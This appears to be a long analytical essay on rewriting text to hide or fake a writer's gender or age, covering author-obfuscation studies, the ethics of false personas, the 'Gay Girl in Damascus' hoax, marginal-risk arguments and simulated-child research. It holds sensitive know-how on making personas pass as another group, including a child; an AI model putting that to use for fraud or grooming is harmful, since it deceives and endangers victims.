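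A real user does not know which profiler she faces. Emmery, Kádár and Chrupała (2021), in *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild*, therefore built their word-replacement tool around a stand-in profiler and tested it on a different one. With a stand-in trained on tweets that researchers could collect in less than a day, their best method cut the real profiler's accuracy on gender from 94% to 42%. With less suitable training data, accuracy fell only to 79%. Human raters also identified about 62% of the better version's passages as altered. On a hostile forum, text that looks altered could attract the attention its writer wanted to avoid.

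Staab and colleagues did this with general language models. One model guesses the writer's traits and explains which words revealed them. A second model edits those words, and the two repeat the process until the first can no longer guess the traits or they reach a set number of rounds. In one example, the first round removed direct references to the author's sex. The first model then relied on subtler turns of phrase, and after the second round it could not guess the author's sex with any certainty. Three rounds reduced the first model's accuracy on real Reddit comments from 66.3% to 45.3%, averaged over several traits. Staab and colleagues did not compare their method with rewriting that alters only style.

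Much of the work since then concerns hiding which individual wrote a text. In *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025) asked two models to paraphrase posts by 25 people and hide who wrote them. The strongest classifiers' average F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.50 with Llama 3.1 and to 0.63 with GPT-4, but the results varied widely between writers. With Llama, one film reviewer's score fell from 0.99 to zero, while another's fell only from 0.98 to 0.84. Someone whose safety depends on paraphrasing cannot easily tell in advance how well it will hide her identity.

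Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025), in *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, found that models told to imitate an author could gradually restore some of the style that obfuscation had removed. Of the four models they tested, o3-mini was the best at both disguising authors and recognising them.

Researchers were still refining the guess-and-edit method in 2026. *GRASP* (2026) describes training a single model to rewrite a text, guess the author's traits from it as a profiler would, and judge whether the rewrite is still readable. The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results.

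### Neutral text or a false identity

A woman who wants to hide her gender when she mentions her husband can write "my partner", which is true and reveals little, or "my wife", which suggests a man. The first neutralises the text, meaning it removes or blurs cues to the writer's group. The second is a swap, which adds cues to another group and so presents a false identity unless the new label happens to be true. Most early tools swapped. Gröndahl and Asokan note that when a profiler has only two labels, making it choose the wrong one amounts to imitating the other group.

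Adelani, Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Preventing Author Profiling through Zero-Shot Multilingual Back-Translation*. They neutralised texts by translating them into another language and back, which tends to remove slang and other personal habits, and swapped them using five style-transfer systems. Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with language models in *IncogniText*. They added a false target, such as an age of 45 for a writer of 30, to the guess-and-edit method of Staab and colleagues. For Adelani and colleagues, the table gives the best result of each approach. For Frikha and colleagues, it compares their own run of the original method with their false-target version, both using the same small model. Lower scores mean the profiler did worse.

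| What the profiler had to infer | Original text | Neutralised | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of Yelp reviewers (Adelani and colleagues, F1 × 100) | 88 | 72 | 34 |
| Eight traits in synthetic conversations (Frikha and colleagues, accuracy) | 71% | 43% | 7% |
| Five traits in real Reddit comments (Frikha and colleagues, accuracy) | 73% | 41% | 13% |

Swapping performed best in every row of the table, and Frikha and colleagues found that the false target was the main reason. Adding the false target lowered the profiler's accuracy from 36.0% to 9.5% when the rest of the method stayed the same, including a rule to stop editing once the guesser was wrong.

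But the way these scores are calculated favours swapping. Frikha and colleagues' profiling prompt requires three guesses even when the comment contains too little information. A profiler that must choose between two genders will be right about half the time on a text that reveals nothing, and almost never on a text that points firmly to the wrong one. Frikha and colleagues report that neutralising prevented less than half of the original leakage for sex. However, even neutralising that fully achieved a writer's aim of leaving people uncertain would only lower a profiler's accuracy from, say, 90% to 50%, a reduction of 44%.

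Emmery and colleagues also point out that reducing a profiler's accuracy to zero gives the writer the opposite label, which she may not want either, for instance if it concerns her politics. In such cases, they consider it better to make the profiler's prediction as uncertain as possible.

Consistent swapping has another weakness. Suppose that half the members of a forum are women and that everyone uses a tool that swaps the writer's gender with probability $q$. An observer who knows this and reads a post that sounds like a woman's can calculate

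$$
P(\text{woman} \mid \text{sounds female}) = \frac{\tfrac12(1-q)}{\tfrac12(1-q)+\tfrac12 q} = 1-q
$$

If the tool always swaps, $q$ is 1 and the observer can be certain that the writer is a man. If it swaps half the time, the observer learns nothing about the writer's gender from the post. Frikha and colleagues propose a similar approach for people who post often, in which the tool picks its target at random from all the possible values, including the true one. Otherwise, an observer who sees many posts might notice which value never appears. Gröndahl and Asokan also found that paraphrases chosen at random worked against a profiler retrained on rewritten texts, while every targeted method they tested failed.

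A tool that randomly chooses which gender the text sounds like suits a whistleblower, who needs investigators to remain unsure. It would not suit a woman avoiding harassment, because her attackers react to the gender they perceive, and half the time she would still sound like a woman. Neutral text might be enough to protect her, and text that sounds male probably would be, provided that human readers respond as classifiers do.

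Neutralising produces better-quality rewrites than swapping. Three volunteers from Adelani and colleagues' laboratory, including some of the researchers, rated how well the rewrites kept the original content on a scale from 1 to 5. Back-translation through Japanese, which neutralises the text, scored 4.16, while Tag&Gen, the style-transfer system that had fooled the gender profiler most often, scored 2.89. Tag&Gen turned a complaint that a hotel was "very poorly run" into "this hotel seems to be gorgeous run". Language models swap far more fluently, but a swap still has to introduce something untrue. The model that graded Frikha and colleagues' rewrites gave them lower scores for invented information, meaning the false cues, though the researchers reply that the writer wanted those cues.

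Back-translation, however, leaves "husband" unchanged, and a score of 72 on Yelp is still well above chance. A language model can replace the word with "partner", and may not need elaborate instructions to do so. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, had a small model rewrite posts by ten bloggers. When the model was given a description of each blogger's habits to suppress, the F1 of a classifier that identified the author fell from 66 to 26. A simple request for a neutral style lowered it to 24 but preserved somewhat less of the content. In a similar test on reviews by nine people, retraining the classifier on rewritten texts partly restored its performance, to 35, compared with 77 on the originals. These results are encouraging for neutral rewriting, but Shetty and colleagues caution that hiding someone's identity does not guarantee hiding their gender and age.

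The evidence therefore supports neutralising as the default for writers who want to avoid being classified, although some of them will still be identifiable by gender or age. Swapping protects better when the writer needs to be taken for a particular gender or age other than their own. Researchers are still working on swapping. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) describes hiding an author by having a model repeatedly rewrite the text as personas with a stated gender, age, education and nationality.

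Yan and colleagues argue that neutral text protects poorly when a trait has few possible values, as gender does in most profilers. Their method edits the cues in a post and adds a short string that makes a profiling model refuse to answer or, in a variant, give the wrong answer. Profiling accuracy fell from around 50% to below 5% on open models. Working out the string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so that part of the method was not available for closed models. The string also doesn't stop a human reader from noticing a cue such as the word "husband".

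### Whether hiding a trait deceives anyone

Suppose a woman asks about brakes on a car-repair forum where members mock women's questions. A defender of pseudonymity would say that she may call her husband either "my partner" or "my wife". The other members have no right to know her gender, and explaining the brakes to someone they take for a man doesn't harm them. A fraudster posing as a 60-year-old widow does harm his victim, because she sends money only as long as she believes him. On this view, deception is wrong when it takes something from people that they would have refused to give had they known the truth.

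One objection is that readers cannot tell people who hide their identity for protection from people who do it to deceive, because both produce the same kind of text and readers don't know their motives. If readers learn that some members invent their identities, they may come to doubt everyone's, as critics of the r/changemyview experiment feared. A persona that starts out harmless can also do harm later. For example, if a woman who poses as a man for protection joins a discussion of how fathers cope with divorce, others may treat her invented experience as evidence.

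This is a serious objection to swapping but a much weaker one to neutralising, since a writer who says "my partner" has told her readers nothing false, even if they assume she is a man. The rewriting may make that assumption more likely, because classifiers tended to label texts "male" after routine rewriting by several language models.

Rewriting text to sound like another gender or age is easiest to defend when neutral text would not keep the writer safe and nobody relies on the false trait. That defence fails once someone acts because they believe the false trait, for example by agreeing to a date, sending money or accepting a personal story as testimony. An honest writer can then stay silent or tell the truth, which a fraudster cannot do without giving up the persona.

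### Fiction and writing for an audience

A novelist can use the same rewriting to make a 15-year-old character sound less like a 50-year-old author. Readers know the character is invented, so the main risk is a stereotype, such as a teenager who says "totally" in every line. Novelists may also want to disguise themselves. J. K. Rowling published *The Cuckoo's Calling* under a man's name, and Shetty and colleagues note that authorship tools helped confirm she had written it.

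Adapting a text for a new audience doesn't change its stated author. A clinic that rewrites a leaflet for teenagers may choose simpler words and different examples, but it still signs the leaflet in its own name. If it published the same advice as the story of an invented 16-year-old patient and presented her as real, it would be using a false persona, even if the advice were sound.

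## The view that wording adds little to online deception

Those who think the added harm is small start from the fact that people posed online as someone of another gender or age long before language models could help them. A clinic that wanted to invent a 16-year-old patient, for example, would not need a model, because any competent writer on its staff could make up her story. They also point out that a false persona needs an account that moderators leave alone, photographs, a past that holds up when checked, and some reason for strangers to believe in it, and that a tool that makes a message sound like a woman's or a pensioner's provides none of these.

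### The "Gay Girl in Damascus" hoax

In February 2011 a blog called *A Gay Girl in Damascus* appeared under the name of Amina Arraf, a 35-year-old Syrian-American lesbian. Its posts about the uprising against President Assad won many readers and admiring press coverage. On 6 June a "cousin" wrote on the blog that the security services had seized her. Supporters campaigned for her release on Facebook, and the US State Department began looking for her. On 12 June Tom MacMaster, a 40-year-old American man studying at Edinburgh University, confessed that he was the real author (*Syrian lesbian blogger turns out to be a married man*, Mail & Guardian, 2011).

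The blog lasted less than four months, but some people had been in touch with the Amina persona for as long as five years, according to Peralta's report for the American broadcaster NPR, *‘Gay Girl In Damascus’ apologizes, reveals she is an American man*. MacMaster kept up the persona without a language model, exchanging some 500 emails with one friend in the last six months.

Photographs and records exposed MacMaster as the writer behind Amina. The Guardian published a picture of Amina that turned out to show a Londoner, Jelena Lecic. Reporters found no trace of Amina or her parents in public records in Georgia or Virginia, and nobody had ever spoken to her. The Committee to Protect Journalists learned that none of her contacts in Syria had met her, according to its *Beyond the Amina hoax*. Amina had given a member of her email group a postal address, and the website The Electronic Intifada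 traced it to MacMaster. NPR matched nine photographs she had sent a friend with pictures MacMaster's wife had put online in 2008.

Amina had also written for LezGetReal, a lesbian news site, and all 135 of her logins there came from Edinburgh. The site's editor, Paula Brooks, had noticed the Edinburgh address early on but accepted Amina's explanation that she was using a proxy, a relay that hides a user's location. Brooks was also an invented persona. Bill Graber, a retired construction worker from Ohio, had run the site under her name since 2008 and claimed to be deaf to avoid speaking on the phone. The site's managing editor "never really questioned whether or not the people were real", according to DW's *Online credibility* (2011).

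One clue did lie in the wording. A reader who had studied Arabic commented on Henry's *Chasing Amina* (2011), a blog post by one of the investigators, that Amina never used Syrian dialect and described Damascus as a tourist would. But the reader posted this after MacMaster had been named, and the clue concerned Amina's nationality rather than her gender. None of these accounts mentions anyone who thought that Amina wrote like a man. A better rewriting tool would not have changed the other clues, which were the stolen photographs, the postal address and the logins.

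The hoax is weaker evidence that such checks protect people. The persona survived for about five years and collapsed only after MacMaster staged her kidnapping, which led several newsrooms to look for her. The Electronic Intifada (2011) commented that exposing such a story does not always take enormous resources but does take someone willing to ask questions. The target of a romance fraud usually has to ask those questions alone. The record is also biased, since nobody can study the personas that were never exposed.

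### Marginal risk, step by step

Marginal risk is the harm a tool adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives six steps for assessing this risk in open models, which are general-purpose models whose trained parameters anyone can download. The steps are adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The baseline can be older technology, such as web search, or closed models, which stay on the developer's computers. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against the steps and found six incomplete.

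Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let non-experts produce pictures of a specific person and plausible defences are hard to find. They do not discuss demographic rewriting, so what follows is an inference from their framework.

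An assessment begins by defining the threat, meaning who would do what and with what resources. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often lump different threats together under "cybersecurity", and the same could happen with "false personas". A fraud ring with paid staff, a lobbyist with a dozen sockpuppets and an adult posing as a child to one victim are separate threats, and a rewriting tool may help one much more than another.

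The risk of online deception is large even without a rewriting tool. OpenAI notes that scammers worked by letter and telegram in the nineteenth century. CPJ pointed out that MacMaster's hoax drew attention away from real prisoners such as Tal al-Mallohi, a Syrian blogger first arrested at 19 and later sentenced to five years. Taylor (2011) reports in *Outrage in Damascus at fake lesbian blogger* that gay bloggers in Syria said the hoax had harmed their community.

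Most existing defences don't depend on wording. A suspicious person can check a photograph, ask for a video call or look for a public record, and a platform can examine logins and account behaviour. Reddit removed most of the r/changemyview accounts even though no user had reported suspecting AI. These defences are unreliable, as the Amina persona showed by lasting five years, but better wording does little to defeat them.

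There is little evidence that rewriting adds to the risk. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that AI makes disinformation easier to produce but that getting people to see it is still the hard part. Their example is a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. The picture was crude, and they attribute its success to the "verified" badge on the account that posted it and to the verified accounts with large followings that shared it.

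OpenAI's 2026 case studies support this view. Some AI-written social media posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts. In the fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men, paid advertisements seem to have attracted many of the targets. The closest example of demographic rewriting in these cases comes from another network, which posed as law firms. Its members mostly used ChatGPT for translation, and sometimes asked for a reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer, requests that concern nationality and profession rather than gender or age.

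A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Let $w$ be the chance that a persona's wording does not give it away, and $r$ the chance that everything else about it holds up. If the two are independent, the persona succeeds with probability $wr$. Perfect wording would raise this to $r$, so the most that any rewriting tool can do is multiply the success rate by

$$
\frac{r}{wr} = \frac{1}{w}
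$$

If wording exposes one persona in ten, $w$ is 0.9 and rewriting can raise the success rate by at most 11%. If it exposes half of them, rewriting could double the rate. Sceptics assume that $w$ was already high for gender and age. The Amina hoax fits that assumption, but one case cannot establish it.

Checks on accounts, photographs and payments can defend against the added risk, because they work whether or not a model wrote the messages. Improving them would also help against people who deceive without a model, as MacMaster did. Blocking the rewriting would do more harm, since it would take the tool away from whistleblowers and from women avoiding harassment. Checking still places a burden on platforms and banks, and on ordinary users, who must become more suspicious of one another.

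Kapoor and colleagues end with uncertainties and assumptions. A weak point in the sceptical case is the assumption that AI improves only the persona's wording. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that also generated images of forged passports and legal notices. Rewriting may add little by itself but still be part of a package that adds a lot.

### The case for regulating use

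Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They observe that the text of a phishing email is ordinary. It might tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask her to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email does not have access to, so a developer could not stop a model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing ordinary ones.

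The argument was made without mention of gender or age, but it applies easily to both. Suppose a man asks a model to make a message about a broken boiler sound as if an elderly woman wrote it. He may be a novelist, a tenant afraid of his landlord, or a fraudster about to ask a stranger for money. The request and the rewrite can be identical in all three cases, so a model that refuses the fraudster will also refuse the novelist and the tenant.

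In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that extensive access to someone's personal information would help a model judge intent, but they warn that it would create new ways for the information to leak. For the tenant, giving the model this access would mean disclosing the identity he wanted to hide.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Cullen's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), goes further and argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes elsewhere. In demographic rewriting, for example, someone who asks to sound 13 in order to win a child's trust has told the model his purpose, and the model can refuse him without affecting honest users. The refusal is worthwhile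 even though it will mostly stop careless people, since he can leave the purpose out of his next request.

Reviewing many requests together can also reveal deception that isn't apparent in any single one. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to review an account's history afterwards than to judge each query as it arrives. On the dating apps of 2026, for example, no single conversation revealed the fraud.

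Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should mainly regulate how people use AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they object that restrictions on AI companies burden toolmakers and honest users for the acts of a few wrongdoers, often before anyone has shown that the harm is real. They cite a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have criminalized distributing bomb-making information on the internet, but the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. A law on false personas could likewise punish people who use them to defraud, and those who knowingly help, while leaving the rewriting itself legal.

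Enforcement is difficult because a prosecutor in Ohio can do little about a scam compound in Cambodia. The company whose model the compound uses is easier to reach, since it has a known address and a legal department. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has been poor at the patient work their approach requires, such as funding defences and coordinating agencies. They also think that developers who profit from AI have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of its misuse. A legislator could accept their explanation of why models cannot judge intent and still want developers to pay for part of the defence.

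### Small gains, repeated

The best reply to the sceptics is that a small gain per message can matter across many messages. Suppose a fraud ring holds 10,000 conversations and succeeds in 100 of them. If perfect wording raises that number by 11%, another 11 people lose their money. If the model also lets the same staff hold ten times as many conversations, there are about 1,110 victims. Most of that increase comes from volume, as in the argument from cost and scale, but the 11% now amounts to 110 people.

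Skill and time also limited past deceivers, which makes MacMaster a misleading precedent. He had photographs from a trip to Syria, knew the region well, had literary ambitions, and spent years on one character. People remember the hoax because he was good at it. For a scam worker who barely speaks the target's language, $w$ may have been close to zero, and a model could raise it greatly. The model could probably supply the missing Syrian dialect too.

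The claim that distribution remains the bottleneck is also weaker than it was. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2023 that generative AI did nothing to reduce the cost of getting disinformation into people's feeds. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes account operators who invented US-based and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Such code reduces the labour of running many accounts, though it does not give a persona followers. In 2025, Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations at OpenAI, described such groups' use of AI as "evolution, not revolution", then added that in AI "evolution moves fast", according to Scripps News.

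Sceptics can answer that these gains come from translation, fluent text and automation, which a ban on demographic rewriting would not remove. They can also point out that the Cambodian network of 2026 was still advertising for human "chatters", with flights and meals included. Their answer is weaker when a deceiver needs only one victim. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that voice-cloning scams can do harm without scale or wide distribution, and the same is true of an adult who writes to a single child.

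## Does rewriting change the gender or age that readers perceive?

The more often wording gives away a false persona, the more rewriting could help a deceiver. Researchers have rarely tested this directly by showing people rewritten messages and asking them to judge the writer's gender or age. Most measurements of perceived gender and age come from classifiers, which use different cues from human readers, so their scores are only indirect evidence of what people perceive.

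### The first measurements

The 2018 system of Subramanian and colleagues scored about 59% on changing gender, against 50% for simply copying the input. It scored 87.4% on switching reviews between positive and negative. The gender rewrites were less successful even though they changed more of the text, sharing fewer word sequences with the originals than the sentiment rewrites did. Gender is probably harder to change because a restaurant review nearly always expresses an opinion of the restaurant but may contain no sign of the writer's gender. For example, "The service was slow" is clearly a complaint, but a man or a woman could have written it.

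The success rate for real changes of gender was probably below 59%, because some requests asked the system to keep the label a review already had, and leaving a woman's review sounding female is easier than making it sound male. Copying reviews unchanged also scored 50% for sentiment, which would be impossible if every request had asked for the opposite sentiment, so about half of the requests must have asked for the existing label.

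Subramanian and colleagues hired crowd workers to say which attribute a rewrite showed, but they report results only for sentiment. For age, they give examples but no scores. The sentiment results still show how far people and classifiers can differ. On a set of short reviews, the classifier found the intended sentiment in 74% to 87% of the system's rewrites, depending on the settings. The crowd workers, who could also answer "neutral", found it in about 70% of the system's rewrites and in only 81% of rewrites written by people. Since readers sometimes miss whether a reviewer liked the food, they may well miss subtler signs of the reviewer's gender.

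Dabas, Madaan and colleagues (2020) came closest to a human test of gender in *Fair Transfer of Multiple Style Attributes in Text*. Their system neutralised a sentence by translating it into French and back, then rewrote it with guidance from two classifiers, one for gender and one for formality. They used it to make sentences from women's reviews sound male and formal. A separate classifier, which was right about gender 81% of the time, gave the women's original sentences an average "male" score of 0.24 out of 1 and the rewritten ones 0.75, about the same as sentences written by men.

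Many of the rewrites did not keep the original meaning. "The people are always super friendly" became "the food is also very good", and "this location is beautiful inside!" became "this place is very good". The system seems to have learned to replace enthusiasm and detail with flat praise. None of its published rewrites has an exclamation mark, which women used more often than men in the training data.

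Dabas and colleagues then showed the output of several systems to 15 people, eight men and seven women aged 20 to 45. Eleven chose the sentences from Dabas and colleagues' system as the ones that sounded male and formal, and four chose those from an older system. This does not show that readers would take the writer for a man, because the participants compared systems and did not guess who had written the text. They had also seen the original reviews and had read in the question that these sounded female. The question combined maleness with formality, so a vote for the more formal text counted as a vote for the more male one. All 15 had studied literature or another humanities subject and had worked on raising awareness of gender bias, which probably made them quicker than most people to notice gender in a review.

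Neither study tested whether people who read only the rewritten text think its writer is of the target gender, and neither had people judge age.

### From one message to many

A success rate of 59% sounds almost useless, but a persona may send hundreds of messages, and weak clues can add up. Suppose that a message rewritten to sound female reads as female 59% of the time, and one rewritten to sound male reads as female 41% of the time. A reader with no prior opinion who receives one message that reads as female should then favour "woman" at odds of 0.59 to 0.41, or 1.44 to 1. The odds from independent messages multiply, so ten messages that all read as female give

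$$
\left(\frac{0.59}{0.41}\right)^{10} \approx 38
$$

or 38 to 1, which is a probability of about 97%.

That is the best case, and it is rare. If each message succeeds 59% of the time, all ten will read as female only about once in 200 attempts. In a more typical set, six read as female and four as male. The four male readings cancel out four of the female ones, and the remaining two give odds of about 2 to 1 in favor of a female writer. With 100 messages, 59 reading as female and 41 as male, the odds reach about 700 to 1. A romance fraud may well involve that many messages, whereas a fake review is a single text.

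The multiplication also assumes that each message gives the reader new evidence, which is not true of messages from one writer. A model told to sound old may put "lovely" into all ten messages, but a reader learns little from seeing the word again. A reader who found it unconvincing the first time will probably find it unconvincing every time. If all ten messages repeat a single cue, they provide no more evidence than one message, and the odds stay at 1.44 to 1. Expectations also link how a reader judges the messages, because someone who has seen a woman's name and photograph is likely to read everything that follows as a woman's writing.

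One factual slip can outweigh many cues of style. If a reader puts the odds that a persona is female at 38 to 1, and the persona then mentions shaving off a beard, a remark that is, say, 100 times as likely to come from a man, the odds should fall to 0.38 to 1, or about 2.6 to 1 in favour of "man". Had the odds been only 2 to 1 before the remark, they would now be 50 to 1 in favour of "man". Real readers are more forgiving and may accept an explanation, as the editor of LezGetReal did when Amina's logins came from Edinburgh. But the remark stays in the chat history, and a suspicious reader can find it later.

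Rewriting messages one at a time gives little protection against such slips. A tool that changes only style should keep the mention of the beard. Even if a tool removes it, the tool can't check the message against what the writer told the same reader earlier.

### How much unaltered text reveals

Rewriting is limited by how well readers can guess a writer's gender or age from genuine text. If readers attributed real women's messages to women 70% of the time, they would also attribute a rewrite indistinguishable from a real woman's message to a woman 70% of the time.

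For classifiers, this limit depends heavily on how much text they have. The Facebook classifier that had more than 4,000 words from each person was right about gender 91.9% of the time, while the one that Dabas and colleagues used on review sentences was right 81% of the time. The classifiers in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* did worse. On unaltered text, their F1 scores (a perfect classifier scores 1) were 0.69 for gender and 0.35 for age group, compared with 0.50 and 0.24 for guessing. The age score is lower partly because there were more than two groups to choose from, but the classifiers also beat guessing by a smaller margin on age.

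Readers would probably identify a stereotyped rewrite as female more often than the average woman's message. For example, the rewrite might mention a manicure, a bridesmaid and a "hubby", though few women mention all three in one message. Such a rewrite would also be less credible, since a reader may decide that it is a parody.

The limit for human readers may be higher or lower than for classifiers. A classifier can weigh thousands of small differences in word frequency that no reader could count, but a reader understands at once that someone who writes "before I retired" is probably not 20. Staab and colleagues found that language models inferred personal traits almost as accurately as people did, which suggests that people can do well when they try, though most people reading a forum post are not trying to work out who wrote it.

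Readers who are not asked to guess a writer's gender may still form an impression of it. In the first part of the study by Dabas and colleagues, participants read ten reviews by women and answered questions about whether they had thought of the writer's gender. For most of the reviews, they felt that the writer's gender and writing style strongly affected how they took the review. The paper does not report how often unprompted readers would have guessed the gender correctly.

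### What ordinary AI editing does to the cues

When people ask a model to tidy up their writing, their apparent age changes more than their apparent gender. The experiment in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* that found a slight shift towards "male" after routine AI editing also measured how detectable each trait remained. Classifiers trained on the original texts predicted the writers' gender and age group from the edited versions.

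| Trait | Score from guessing | Original text | After AI rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Age group | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The classifiers lost about a third of their advantage over guessing when judging gender, and about 85% of it when judging age. Their mistakes about age tended to attribute the rewritten texts to older writers, a large effect by the usual statistical standards.

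This kind of editing therefore hides a writer's age from a simple classifier, and a teenager who only wants her grammar corrected may come across as an adult. The shifts in age and gender would make it harder for a middle-aged man to pose as a teenage girl and easier for a young woman to pose as an older man.

The age result needs some caution because the classifiers were poor at predicting age even before the editing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A classifier trained on AI-edited text might recover some of the lost cues. The editing models, such as GPT-3.5, are also old by 2026 standards. Nobody asked human readers how old the writers seemed.

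### Flattened personas

When a model writes a persona's text from scratch, the text can be easy to recognise as a particular group's without closely resembling what members of that group write. Lutz, Sen and colleagues studied this in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) because researchers increasingly use such personas in place of survey respondents. They had five open models write self-descriptions and social media bios as people from 15 groups, each a combination of gender and ethnicity.

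They measured stereotyping in two main ways. They counted "marked" words, which a model used significantly more often for a given group than for a reference group of white or male personas. They also measured how much the descriptions of a single group differed from one another in meaning. A model that gives every Hispanic woman the same interests would score badly on both measures.

Nonbinary personas had the most marked words and the least variety, while male personas were among the most varied. Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were also less varied than those of other ethnic groups. Although all the prompts were in English, the models replied in another language up to 10.5% of the time for Hispanic personas and at most 0.8% of the time for any other ethnic group.

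Lutz and colleagues point out that there is little evidence that real people's self-descriptions can be told apart by gender and ethnicity alone, so a model whose self-descriptions do differ in this way has probably exaggerated the part those traits play in people's lives. Models stereotyped less when the prompt conveyed the identity through a name such as "Ms. Garcia" than when it stated the group outright. Larger models did not solve the problem. The best results came from OLMo 2 7B, one of the smallest models tested, rather than the largest, Llama 3.3 70B.

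The experiment did not cover age, and it measured the texts without asking readers to judge them. Flattening may make a persona more convincing to people outside the group, because the stereotype matches what they expect, while members of the group are more likely to recognize it as an outsider's stereotype.

### Simulated children

The most careful attempts to make a model sound a particular age come from research on child safety. Researchers need realistic children's questions to test whether a chatbot responds safely to children, but they cannot ethically expose real children to harmful answers. Several teams have therefore had one model play the child while another replies.

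*Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) simulated users in four age groups from 6 to 17. It compared their language with transcripts of real children's speech from the CHILDES database on average utterance length, vocabulary variety and complexity of sentence structure. The youngest simulated group averaged 4.2 for utterance length, compared with 4.1 for the real children. The oldest averaged 9.8, compared with 10.1 for the real children. None of the differences was statistically significant.

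That evidence is limited, because a test can miss a real difference, and a text can match a child's average sentence length while sounding nothing like a child. In addition, CHILDES records speech, whereas the simulated users were supposed to be typing. Murali and colleagues do not claim to replicate real children, because checking this would take a large collection of conversations between children and AI systems, which does not exist. They aimed only to produce language plausible enough to test a chatbot.

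They also asked experts to review the output, and report that the experts could reliably tell the age groups apart. Studies rarely ask people to judge the apparent age of text written by a model. The result shows that the simulated groups differed from one another, but not that a simulated nine-year-old would pass for a real one. In one published sample, a simulated teenager of 15 to 17 is asked for help with fractions and replies "im happy to assist", which has casual spelling but sounds like a chatbot.

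In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) had Gemma 4, an open model from Google, ask questions as a child aged 7 to 11. Three annotators judged 70% of a 100-message sample clearly child-like, 26% child-like with minor issues and 4% not child-like. The sample included no messages from real children, so we don't know how those would have scored. The annotators also knew the intended age, which made their task easier than guessing an age without help.

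Those ratings look less impressive over a whole conversation. If each message independently had a 70% chance of being clearly child-like, fewer than three in 100 conversations would reach ten messages without a minor issue. The true figure could be much higher because messages are not independent, as the odds example showed. A real child in the conversation would also probably overlook most minor issues.

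A child's age also shows in what she does not know. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared the test results of real fifth-graders, who are usually 10 or 11, with those of six models told to act like them. The students answered about 69% of the questions correctly, while the models answered between 96% and 99% correctly. Newer models were no better at matching the students' scores. GPT-5.4 scored 97%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest score.

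If a model writes the answers for a child persona, they could expose the deception by showing more knowledge than a child would have. This offers limited protection in practice, because few people test a new acquaintance's school knowledge. A deceiver can also write the messages himself and have a model change only the style, so that he controls what the persona appears to know.

*Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025) compares texts that models produced from a series of images with texts that German children wrote about the same images, taken from the Litkey Corpus. Neither Murali and colleagues nor Arif and colleagues compared their simulated children with real children's writing. The comparison is the right kind of check for style, but it does not test whether readers can tell the texts apart, and describing a picture is a different task from chatting.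 *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (May 2026) noted that there was still no systematic research on extracting age-specific skills from real children's data and building them into an AI agent.

The age that chatbots perceive also affects how they answer. Arif and colleagues wrote 500 questions that a child might ask, such as whether it is okay to lie to make someone happy. They then made a second version of each that implied a child was speaking, in this case by mentioning a school friend's drawing. Another model rated the answers of 13 chatbots for how well they suited a child, on a scale from 1 to 5. Implying the child's age raised the average rating by 0.89 points, about half the 1.67-point increase from stating it outright. The hints were often facts about the child's life, so the experiment does not show what a change of style alone would do.

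### Why one person is harder to imitate than a group

Sounding like a particular person is a stricter test, and models often fail it. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) asked six models to imitate the writing of 400 people. Each model received a summary of a text and five samples of its author's writing, and had to write the text in that author's style. Software trained to judge whether two texts have the same author then compared each imitation with the original. The researchers also gave four of the models only the summary, to see how much the samples helped.

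| Type of writing | Judged to be by the same author, summary only | Judged to be by the same author, with five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Forum posts | 49–57% | 50–66% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The near-perfect scores for news must come mostly from the subject matter and the standard form of a news report, because the models did almost as well without seeing any of the journalist's writing. Samples helped more with emails and blogs, but about four-fifths of the blog imitations still failed. Increasing the number of samples to as many as ten hardly helped. Personal style seems hardest to copy in informal writing, which is also the kind most false personas use.

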